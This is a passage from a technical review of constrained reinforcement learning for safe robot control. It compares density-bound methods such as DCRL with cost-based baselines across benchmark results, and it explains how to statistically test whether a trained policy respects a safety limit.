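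The random starts also determine which values of ε are feasible. The standard environment draws the starting speed evenly between −1 and 1 radian per second, so the starting density is 1/(4π) ≈ 0.08 per unit of angle and speed. The visitation density must be at least 1−γ times this, or about 0.0008 at γ = 0.99. If ε is smaller, no policy can meet the bound, and the penalties for slow states in the quadrant will keep growing. The experiment's description and settings don't give a value for ε either, so the published plot could come from an infeasible problem in which the penalties were still rising.

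The plot also uses a natural logarithmic scale for density, so a difference of one unit means a factor of 2.7. This makes rare visits visible but total time hard to judge. Counting the recorded states in the quadrant would be more informative and would not require a density model. The released program has an `analyze` mode for trained models, so adding this count should take little work.

### Constrained exploration in 2026

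Wolf and colleagues study agents that have no goal and try to spread their visits as widely as possible. The framework can limit any discounted cost, so it can also bound visits to a hazard.

Their method, PGP (Policy Gradient Penalty), has no multiplier to learn. It subtracts a fixed constant β times the square of the violation. In the two-route example, the agent would maximise

5 + 3p − β max(0, 0.9p − 0.09)².

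At the best p, the density exceeds the limit by about 1.67/β. With β = 10, the robot takes the short route in 28.5% of runs instead of the permitted 10%. With β = 100, it does so in 11.9%. The method therefore slightly violates the limit whenever the limit restricts a route with higher reward. The designer can make the violation acceptable by choosing a large enough β, or offset it by training with a slightly stricter limit.

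PGP avoids the delay that makes multipliers overshoot. Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy can come as close as desired to the best objective and to the limit. Their proof assumes only that some policy satisfies the constraint, while many primal-dual guarantees also need a safety margin. In a grid world, PGP worked well with different values of β and with noisy gradients. In two continuous control tasks, the policies late in training stayed within the constraint.

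These experiments support using a squared penalty to stabilize training, but they don't test whether an agent can avoid a hazard and still finish a task. Putting one region off limits only slightly reduces an exploring agent's coverage, but it may block a robot's best route to its destination.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues with a second policy that seeks out safety violations is more informative on this point, although it used ordinary safety costs instead of density bounds. Their point robot had to reach a goal, and they reported both its unsafe steps per episode and its return. Reporting both measures for the unstable squares and the pendulum's upper right quadrant would show far more clearly how well DualCRL works.

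## Comparisons on many bounds and standard benchmarks

A task with a single hazard cannot distinguish DCRL from methods that limit an ordinary cost, as the tie on the Mars rover task showed. Density bounds should be more useful when many places each have their own limit. Qin and colleagues tested DCRL on several such problems and on standard benchmarks with ordinary cost limits.

### The baselines and their converted limits

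DCRL had three main competitors:

- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) looks for the highest reward among policies that are close to the current one and respect the cost limit.
- PCPO (Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization) first improves the reward as if there were no limit, then moves the policy back to the nearest one that respects it.
- RCPO, the method from the rover task, learns the size of its cost penalty during training.

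Qin and colleagues write that PCPO projects the action, but it projects the policy, as the benchmark paper *GUARD* (2023) explains.

These baselines need cost limits, so Qin and colleagues converted the density limits using the duality of Chen and Ames. The conversion is exact for a single state. For many states, the designer can define a separate cost for each state or a single total cost. The paper doesn't specify which the baselines received, but a total seems more likely because Qin and colleagues object to learning a value function for every state. A baseline with only a total limit could overload one charging station and stay within the limit by underusing another.

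### Electric vehicles in Manhattan

The vehicle task uses a road map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. A vehicle starts at a random intersection and drives to a goal. It loses reward in proportion to the distance it covers and gains 10 points on arrival. It picks a direction at every intersection, and at a charging station it also picks a charging time between 0 and 1, where 1 fills an empty battery.

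The task has two requirements. The battery must not run low, so the density of low-energy states has an upper limit, which Qin and colleagues set to 0 on their project page. Vehicles must also not crowd the charging stations, so the density at each station has an upper limit too. Charging for longer helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

Each episode contained one vehicle, and Qin and colleagues accumulated the density over 2,000 episodes to simulate 2,000 vehicles on the road. They averaged the results of 10 independent trials. All the methods kept enough energy in the battery. Only DCRL kept the stations below their limits, and it earned the highest reward.

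The higher reward is surprising if the baselines were given a single limit equal to the sum of the station limits. Any policy that meets every station limit also meets that total, so the best policy under the total earns at least as much reward. In that case, the baselines must have fallen short of their best policies, which suggests that the difference comes from training and not from the type of limit. Or the conversion may have given the baselines a stricter total.

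If the baselines instead had one limit per station, they were given the same problem as DCRL. RCPO would have had 137 multipliers, each rising while its station was too full, as in DCRL. Overfull stations would then probably be due to a poor step size or too little training. The experiment therefore shows that DCRL can handle 137 bounds at once, but it doesn't show that a cost-based method can't. Running RCPO with one cost and one multiplier per station would settle the question.

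Even a policy that respects every station limit can cause queues. If each of 2,000 vehicles has a 1% chance of using a station, the station gets 20 visits on average, but the density doesn't show whether they are spread out or all happen at once. The vehicles also can't react to a queue, because their state contains only their position and remaining energy.

### A hot motor and a spraying drone

In the motor task, the controller sets the duty cycle, the share of time in which an electric motor receives power. The motor has to follow a randomly changing reference speed, and the reward falls as the motor's speed gets further from it. A density limit restricts how much time the motor spends at high temperatures. DCRL earned the highest reward and respected the limit.

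Qin and colleagues also plot how the controllers behave. DCRL reduces the power once the motor is hot, even if the reference speed is still high, and raises it again after the motor cools. RCPO stops increasing the power but doesn't reduce it, so the motor stays hot and exceeds the limit. DDPG without a constraint keeps increasing the power.

If the limit covers the total time above one temperature, the motor task is the same type of problem as the rover task, and RCPO's penalty should have kept rising until the motor cooled down. If the limit varies with temperature, converting it to a total loses information. For example, if the motor may spend up to 6% of its time between 90 and 100 degrees and up to 1% above 100, a total limit of 7% would let it spend all 7% above 100 degrees.

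In the drone task, a drone sprays pesticide at a constant rate while crossing a field with five regions, so the time it spends over a region determines how much pesticide lands there. Each region has a lower and an upper pesticide limit. In the main test, DCRL treated the largest share of the field correctly and reached the far corner in the fewest steps. With two other sets of limits, RCPO, a cost-based method, respected the limits about as well as DCRL but took longer to cross the field. Cost-based methods can therefore handle at least a small number of bounds.

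### Tasks with ordinary cost limits

Five more tasks come from the original CPO experiments and Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In Point-Gather, a point robot collects apples and should rarely touch bombs. In Point-Circle and Ant-Circle, a point robot or a four-legged one follows a circular path and should rarely leave a marked area. In Car-Goal and Car-Button, a car drives to a goal or presses the correct button while avoiding hazards.

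DCRL generally earned the highest reward within the limits. In Ant-Circle, where the results varied most, it trailed PCPO for the first 400 iterations and then overtook it. Costs settled near the limit only after about 600 iterations, so the early difference in reward may partly reflect how strictly each policy kept to the limit.

These tasks already have cost limits, so Qin and colleagues converted those limits into density constraints for DCRL. A cost limit restricts the sum of ρ(s)c(s) over all states, where c(s) is the cost of a step in s. If DCRL restricts this sum directly, its penalty in s is one multiplier times c(s), the same as RCPO's. Any difference in reward between the two must then come from the learning method, the step sizes or the cost estimates. Whether DCRL updates its policy with DDPG or TRPO could be enough to produce a visible gap.

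### What dual ascent adds

The delivery task, in which vans drive from service points to a shipping centre, tests how DCRL updates its multipliers. The task sets lower bounds on visits to each service point, so the multipliers act as bonuses. The results are therefore not direct evidence about keeping an agent out of a hazard.

The table fully compares dual ascent with the cross-entropy search described earlier. Both methods use Q-learning for the policy, with a time limit of 600 seconds. The last two columns give the average distance a van travels.

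| Service points | Minimum density | Search, seconds | Dual ascent, seconds | Search, distance | Dual ascent, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 163.69 | 1.35 | 3.85 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 183.81 | 2.05 | 5.36 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 466.32 | 4.31 | 5.12 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 227.15 | 3.41 | 5.80 | 5.58 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 527.26 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| 20 | 0.5 | timed out | 5.28 | – | 6.27 |
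| 100 | 0.1 | 161.62 | 3.53 | 10.26 | 10.23 |
| 100 | 0.3 | timed out | 116.24 | – | 12.13 |
| 100 | 0.5 | timed out | 153.86 | – | 14.06 |

At a minimum of 0.1, the search takes about as long for 100 points as for 10, so the number of points alone doesn't explain its failures. A higher minimum probably makes more of the bounds binding, so the search has to find the right values for more bonuses at once. Dual ascent also slows down, but it solves every case within the time limit.

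DCRL doesn't always find the best policy. With 10 points, its distance falls from 2.91 to 2.66 when the minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The second policy also satisfies the looser minimum, so the best distance at 0.1 is at most 2.66, unless the network changed between the tests. With 20 points and a minimum of 0.3, the random search found a shorter solution than DCRL. A linear program could compute the exact optimum for a known network of this size and would be a more informative comparison than a random search.

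### How far the comparison can be trusted

Qin and colleagues sensibly gave all the methods the same number of neural network parameters and ran CPO and PCPO on their original code. RCPO had no official code, so they wrote their own version and checked that it matched the original performance. But a step size that works on RCPO's original tasks may be wrong for the vehicle or motor task, and the paper doesn't describe how much they tuned each method.

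The creators of Safety-Gym had already concluded from their own baseline results that its tasks need stronger or better-tuned algorithms, as quoted in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

Only the delivery results are in a table. The others are plots of averages, which can show a large gap but not whether each run stayed within its limit. If nine runs reach 80% of a limit and one reaches 250%, the average is 97%. The vehicle plot also shows only the 16 stations with the highest densities. That is reasonable if every station has the same limit, but a station with a lower density could exceed a very low limit without appearing in the plot.

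### A later rerun of DCRL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, reran DCRL on the spraying drone and on a task of distributing medical supplies in Beijing. Their constraints are rules such as "if region A gets more than a certain amount, region B must get a minimum". DCRL cannot directly express such a rule, but the rule holds whenever its condition is false or its conclusion is true, so they trained one version of DCRL for each case.

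SCRL, the paper's own method, keeps a penalty for both cases and chooses between them at random, usually favoring the one that has been easier to satisfy. Under the priority rule in the table, if the regions can't all get enough, they must at least get equal amounts. The figures are average violations over 10 runs, so 0 is best.

| Task | RCPO | DCRL, condition false | DCRL, conclusion true | SCRL |
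|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, simple rule | 5.07 | 0 | 10.15 | 0 |
| Medical, priority rule | 33.36 | 32.15 | 7.95 | 0 |
| Spraying, simple rule | 11.49 | 3.52 | 4.69 | 0.01 |
| Spraying, priority rule | 1.26 | 0 | 3.88 | 0 |

DCRL satisfied the rule in two of its eight versions. Since satisfying either case is enough, a designer could train both versions for each task and keep the better one, which would have solved two of the four tasks. The successful version earned almost as much reward as SCRL in the medical task with the simple rule (−14.65 versus −13.12), but much less in the spraying task with the priority rule (−31.29 versus −9.46).

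A third type of task imposes all the requirements at once, without an if-then rule. On the spraying version, DCRL's average violation was 20.3, slightly worse than the 19.54 of DDPG with no constraint. However, some of these requirements limit the difference between two regions, which separate density bounds cannot express exactly. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the requirements may be impossible to satisfy together.

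The RCPO results illustrate how converting the constraints can weaken a baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave RCPO an approximate cost function instead of the density constraints. In the medical task with the simple rule, RCPO earned the same reward as unconstrained DDPG (−2.09) and its violations were about as high, so the converted cost apparently did little to restrict the policy. The same could have happened to the baselines in the vehicle task.

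Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists further DCRL results in its entry for Qin and colleagues, including scores on two tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton2. These scores are unusable because the site gives a "normalized reward" of 28 for PointGoal2 but only 0.24 for the easier PointGoal1, shows no costs, and attributes the scores to a paper with no experiments on these tasks.

### Where constrained methods stand in 2025 and 2026

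PointGoal2 and PointButton2 are tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety-Gym. A point robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and the 2 marks the hardest level. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the common cost limit for the Goal and Button tasks, which is 25 per 1,000-step episode. If every unsafe step costs 1, up to 2.5% of the robot's steps can be unsafe.

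Most methods exceeded even this limit in the benchmark's original results. On PointButton2, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports average costs of 47.68 for CPO, 41.49 for PCPO and 53.82 for RCPO. Of the eight constrained methods in its table, only TRPO with a learned multiplier stayed within the limit, at 24.94. Its return was 4.87, compared with 27.96 for an unconstrained method. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PCPO again achieved good returns on the Goal and Button tasks but found no policy within the limit.

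Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit to 0 and trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. These are some of their results on PointGoal2:

| Method | Average return | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | 85% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |

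CPO's return may be negative because, while the policy breaks the limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. If a robot sometimes turns onto a wet patch after going through a doorway, CPO won't make it more likely to use the doorway as long as there is any chance of a wrong turn, even though the robot could learn to turn the other way. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed share of the fastest possible cost reduction in each update, which leaves room to improve the reward. Wagner and colleagues add that with a limit of 0, multipliers can only rise, so methods that use them depend heavily on the starting value.

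SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 is below the usual limit of 25, but 32% of its episodes contain a violation, and the average cost of those episodes is about 56.

Offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, do somewhat better on average cost. On a scale where the limit is 1, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reaches 0.77 on PointGoal2 and 0.81 on PointButton2. The spread for the 0.81 is 1.36, so some results were probably far above the limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches 0.68 and 0.91 on the same tasks. COptiDICE, an offline method that estimates density ratios, is the method in these tables most similar to density-based training. Its costs were 1.92 and 1.51. Both papers print the same COptiDICE figures, so the figures probably come from one experiment.

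A simple Lagrange multiplier can still compete. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), PPO-Lag was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels. It did much worse in the tests of Wagner and colleagues, but they used a limit of 0, whereas CRAX counts a cost below 25 as safe. CRAX also trains agents for much longer, with 500 million steps on its easiest level. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still describes primal-dual training, the family that includes PPO-Lag, as often severely unstable in practice.

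Returns from different papers are hard to compare, even on tasks with similar names. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) makes each simulation step 2.5 times as long to speed up learning, which lets a robot travel further in the same number of steps. The difficulty level matters even more. For Moghimi and Avila Pires (2026), Wizwand lists returns of 25.4 on PointGoal1 and 10.2 on PointGoal2, but no costs. Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 23.8 for CSPO on "PointGoal", which is therefore probably the easier level. Yu and colleagues tested structural dual adaptation on other benchmarks, so their results don't help with this ranking.

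None of these comparisons includes DCRL. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of practical planning problems, tests eight safe learning algorithms, including CPO but not DCRL. Adding DCRL to PointGoal2 would reveal little about density bounds, because the task has only one limit, on total cost, so DCRL would solve the same problem as PPO-Lag. A more useful benchmark would set a separate limit for each hazard, give every method all of those limits, and report the visits to each hazard in every run.

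## Deciding whether a trained policy passes

A designer needs to test the final policy before deciding whether to deploy it, because benchmarks only compare algorithms and the training log covers a policy that was still changing. A training run that oscillates can end on a policy that exceeds its limit tenfold.

### The acceptance test

1. Freeze the policy exactly as it will run, including how it picks actions. If a policy takes the short route in 60% of training runs but the deployed version always picks the likeliest action, it will take the short route every time.
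2. Write down the pass conditions and the number of episodes before looking at any results.
3. Run fresh episodes from the start distribution of the real task, each as long as a real run.
4. Report the region total D(U), the share of episodes that enter U, the longest unbroken stay in U and the share of episodes that reach the goal.
5. Run a policy trained without the limit from the same starts and report the same four figures.

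Here are invented results for three robots with a limit of D(U) ≤ 0.001, at γ = 0.99 and with 3,000 episodes each:

| Policy | Region total | Episodes that enter U | Longest stay | Episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a limit | 0.0185 | 96% | 2 steps | 99% |
| Robot A | 0 | 0% | none | 97% |
| Robot B | 0 | 0% | none | 4% |
| Robot C | 0.0004 | 0.1% | 60 steps | 98% |

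All three robots are within the limit, but only A is clearly fit to deploy. B rarely leaves its starting place. C got stuck on the patch for 60 steps in three episodes, which may be acceptable for a puddle but not for a fire. The first row shows that the hazard lies on the natural route. If the unconstrained robot had entered U in only 1% of episodes, A's clean record would be much weaker evidence of what the limit achieved.

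### How many episodes to run

If a policy enters the unsafe region U in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing no entry in n independent episodes is (1−p)ⁿ. After n episodes without an entry, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A designer therefore needs about 3,000 episodes without an entry to show that the entry rate is below 0.1%. The pendulum experiment of De Cooman and Suykens recorded 8,000 states, but they came from only 40 episodes. Even if none of them entered U, 40 episodes would show only that the rate is below about 7%.

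The same rule is used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided n is above 30. Because 3/n is an upper bound rather than an estimate, the rule can make some unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are, according to the drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

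If some episodes do enter U, the test needs to be longer:

| Entries seen in n episodes | 95% upper limit on the entry rate | Episodes needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 10,500 |

A longer test that allows a few entries also fails fewer good policies. A policy with a true entry rate of 0.03% has only a 41% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without an entry. The same policy passes about 90% of the time if the designer allows up to five entries in 10,500 episodes.

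Changing the plan midway weakens the test. If a designer plans 3,000 episodes but extends the test to 4,750 whenever exactly one entry occurs, a policy with a true rate of 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Testing many checkpoints weakens the test more. If 20 saved policies all have a true rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 3,000 episodes without an entry. The designer should choose a checkpoint on one set of episodes and test it on another.

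When the requirement limits the probability of entering U, testing that probability directly takes far fewer episodes than testing D(U). At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that at most 1% of runs enter U within 100 steps required D(U) ≤ 0.000037. If none of n test episodes enters U, the test limits D(U) only to about 3/n, because an episode outside the test could spend all its time in U. The designer would therefore need over 80,000 episodes without an entry to verify the limit on D(U), but only about 300 to verify the 1% entry rate.

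The rule also assumes that the test detects every entry. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and recording its position ten times a second can cross a 5 cm strip between two records, so the test would miss the entry. If both the robot and the simulator are deterministic, repeating an episode from the same starting position adds no information. 3,000 episodes from 30 starting positions then count as only 30, and the upper limit is about 9.5%.

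### One trained model and the next

One policy passing the test is weak evidence that the same training program will produce a safe policy next time. Training starts from random weights and depends on random exploration, so two runs can end with different policies. If one run in ten produces a policy that always takes the robot across the patch, the policies from the other nine can still pass without ever crossing it.

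To judge the training method, the designer has to count trained models instead of episodes. If five models all pass, the designer can conclude only that fewer than about 45% of training runs fail. To show a failure rate below 5%, the designer needs 59 models that all pass. Pooling 300 episodes from each of ten models gives weaker evidence than 3,000 independent episodes would, because all the episodes from one model share its faults.

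Small changes in the training setup can also affect whether a policy meets the safety limit. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) trained a simulated robot with a primal-dual method, using five random seeds for each setting. Of the policies produced during training, 27% met the safety limit when the multiplier started at 0, compared with 85% when it started at 4. A policy therefore needs a new acceptance test after any retraining, fine-tuning or change of settings.

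### What a satisfied limit leaves open

D(U) averages over starting positions and episodes, so it can be low even if the robot always fails from one starting position. If 1% of runs start beside the patch, and all of those runs but no others enter it, the overall entry rate is 1%. If someone then moves the charging station so that 20% of runs start beside the patch, the entry rate rises to 20% with the same policy.

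Reporting results by starting area reveals such cases. The harm can also be bounded in advance, because if the new start distribution makes no start more than k times as likely as before, the entry rate and D(U) can rise by at most a factor of k.

A change in the dynamics is harder to contain because its effect can add up over the steps. Let ε be the largest share of next-state probability that the change shifts in any one step. The chance of entering U within H steps can rise by at most Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, a tested rate of 0.1% could rise to as much as 10.1%. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* warns that even small differences between training and deployment can cause highly unsafe behaviour. Repeating the acceptance test with more slippery floors, weaker motors and noisier sensors shows how close the policy is to failing.

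The limit also covers only the finished policy. Violations early in training do no harm in a simulator, but a real robot may damage itself long before it has a policy worth testing.

### A limit of exactly zero

One reply is that these problems come from allowing a positive number of visits. Chen and Ames set the limit to 0 when the ban is absolute. A limit of 0 does forbid visits, because d(s) is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each time step. If the sum is 0, every term is 0, so the agent has no chance of being in s at any time, from any start that can occur.

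A zero limit is also less sensitive to changes in the dynamics, because meeting it depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. If a slip onto the patch is impossible in both the model and reality, other changes in the probabilities don't affect whether the policy meets the limit.

However, samples cannot show that a policy meets this limit. A policy that enters U once in 10,000 episodes has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test episodes without entering it. Even a million episodes without an entry are still consistent with a rate of 3 in a million. At that rate, a fleet that makes 100,000 runs a day would enter U about twice a week. An estimated density of exactly 0 means only that no recorded state was inside U or close enough to it to contribute to the kernel estimate.

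The designer needs a model of the environment to prove that the true density is 0. A program can then start from every possible initial state, follow every move that has a positive probability under the policy, and check that none leads into U. Many learned policies fail this check because they give every action some probability, so if any sequence of actions leads from an initial state into U, they will eventually take it.

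### When an average is too weak

Designers who need more than an average have several options, and each requires different information:

| Approach | What the designer must supply | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Staying inside a safe set | A set of states the agent can always remain in, and a way to recognise it | No visits to U from any start in the set |
| Safe updates throughout training | A safe first policy and enough episodes for each update | The average cost very probably stays within its limit after each update |
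| Planning for the worst case | A model and a set of possible disturbances or errors | The planned level of safety or reward under everything in that set |
| Pulling visits towards a reference | A distribution of desirable states and a distance between states | No limit on visits to U |

**Safe sets.** An agent can be outside U and still be unable to avoid entering it. For example, a robot driving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so if it is 1.5 metres from the patch, no action can keep it off. Hard state-wise methods therefore keep the agent in a control-invariant set outside U, where every state has at least one action that keeps the agent in the set.

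Cheng and colleagues explain that these methods guarantee safety at every state, while primal-dual methods guarantee it only on average. But the largest safe set is usually unknown, so designers often use a smaller one, which restricts exploration and lowers the reward. For example, if the braking robot's designer is unsure of the floor's grip and assumes half the braking power, the robot must stay 4 metres away instead of 2.

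A learned safe set gives weaker protection. Yang and colleagues define a policy's feasible region as the states from which it can never reach a violation. In theory, their safety function E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps to the first violation, is 0 throughout this region. A neural network's estimate is almost never exactly 0, so they treat a state as safe if its estimated value is at most 0.1. At γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a violation in 230 steps has a value just under 0.1 and therefore counts as safe.

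*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* builds its set from estimated visit densities. The agent simulates several runs and uses the safest segments as a prompt, so it can adapt without retraining. The method keeps the agent in familiar states, which helps when unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, but a marked hazard that the recorded runs often crossed could count as familiar.

**Safe updates.** Mestres and colleagues designed RL-SGF (Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow) so that a designer can stop training at any time and still have a safe policy. Let g(θ) be the policy's average discounted cost minus its limit, where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The policy is safe if g(θ) ≤ 0. RL-SGF chooses the change Δ that most improves the return, with a deduction for large changes, subject to

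αh g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where α and h are positive constants with αh < 1. If h is small enough, the last term is at least as large as the error from treating g as a straight line. The new policy then satisfies g(θ+Δ) ≤ (1−αh) g(θ). With αh = 0.5, an update can use up at most half of the remaining safety margin. (The printed lemma assumes a limit on the slope of g, but this argument needs a limit on how quickly the slope changes.)

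RL-SGF estimates g and the gradients from episodes. With enough episodes, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1−2δ, where the designer chooses δ. The number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but it also grows as the margin shrinks. This is a problem because the best permitted policy usually uses its whole allowance, which leaves no margin.

In tests with five obstacles and a robot that could move in any direction, 99.96% of RL-SGF's policies during training were safe, compared with 99.88% of CPO's. RL-SGF also achieved a higher return than CPO or the primal-dual method. A robot that had to steer like a car started with an unsafe policy, and RL-SGF quickly made the policy safe.

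The theory doesn't fully explain this success. Mestres and colleagues used 100 episodes per update in the first task. For small updates and a 95% guarantee, their formula requires far more than 290,000, even with the widest possible safety margin. They suspect their bounds are too conservative for this task.

"Safe" also has a weak meaning here, because g is still an average. In the limit of no discounting, the cost in the first task guarantees only that at least about half of the episodes avoid a collision. The looser setting for the second robot gives no guarantee. To use RL-SGF with a limit b on D(U), the designer can set the cost to 1−b inside U and −b elsewhere. Standing still in a safe place can often serve as the first policy.

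**Worst-case planning.** Chen and Ames's test against the strongest possible push requires the equations of motion and a limit on the push. Other robust methods allow for errors in the model's probabilities. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that choose the action with the best value under the worst next-state distribution within a set distance of the model's prediction:

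V(s) = maxₐ min_P [r(s,a) + γ × (average of V(s′) under P)].

They measure this distance by optimal transport, which treats each probability distribution as a pile of sand. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far.

The choice of disturbance set affects how strict a safety requirement the designer can set. If no push can move the robot more than 2 cm, a robot 20 cm from the patch is safe for the next step. A Wasserstein radius of 2 cm limits only the average movement, so in the worst case 10% of the probability can move 20 cm onto the patch. A complete ban on visits may therefore be feasible with bounded pushes but impossible with the Wasserstein set.

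**Reference distributions.** Optimal transport can also measure how far a policy's visits are from a distribution that the designer considers safe. *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2024) tested this in a 15 × 15 grid, with a reference distribution that gave less weight to squares next to borders or obstacles. After each episode, the program calculated the optimal transport plan from the policy's long-run visits to the reference and gave the agent a bonus for moves that followed the plan.

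The agent hit obstacles 30% less often than ordinary Q-learning over 500 training episodes, averaged over five seeds. Its measured return was also higher, but the comparison is unfair because that return included the bonuses. The method also scales poorly, because the program has to solve the transport problem again after every episode and even this small grid has 50,625 pairs of squares.

A reference distribution is useful when some safe places are better than others, but closeness to it doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the reference divides its weight equally between two safe rooms 10 metres apart. A robot that always stays in one room is safe, but half of its visits would have to move 10 metres to match the reference, so its distance from the reference is 5 metres. Another robot spends 49% of its time in the first room, 50% in the second, and 1% on a hazardous patch 1 metre from the first.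 Its distance is 0.01 metres, so it receives a smaller penalty than the safe robot. Zhu and colleagues similarly warn that a poor reference can push learning in the wrong direction.

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses optimal transport to steer the agent towards predictable behaviour. This can help when accidents come from erratic actions, but predictable behaviour can still be unsafe, as when a robot drives across the patch in every run.
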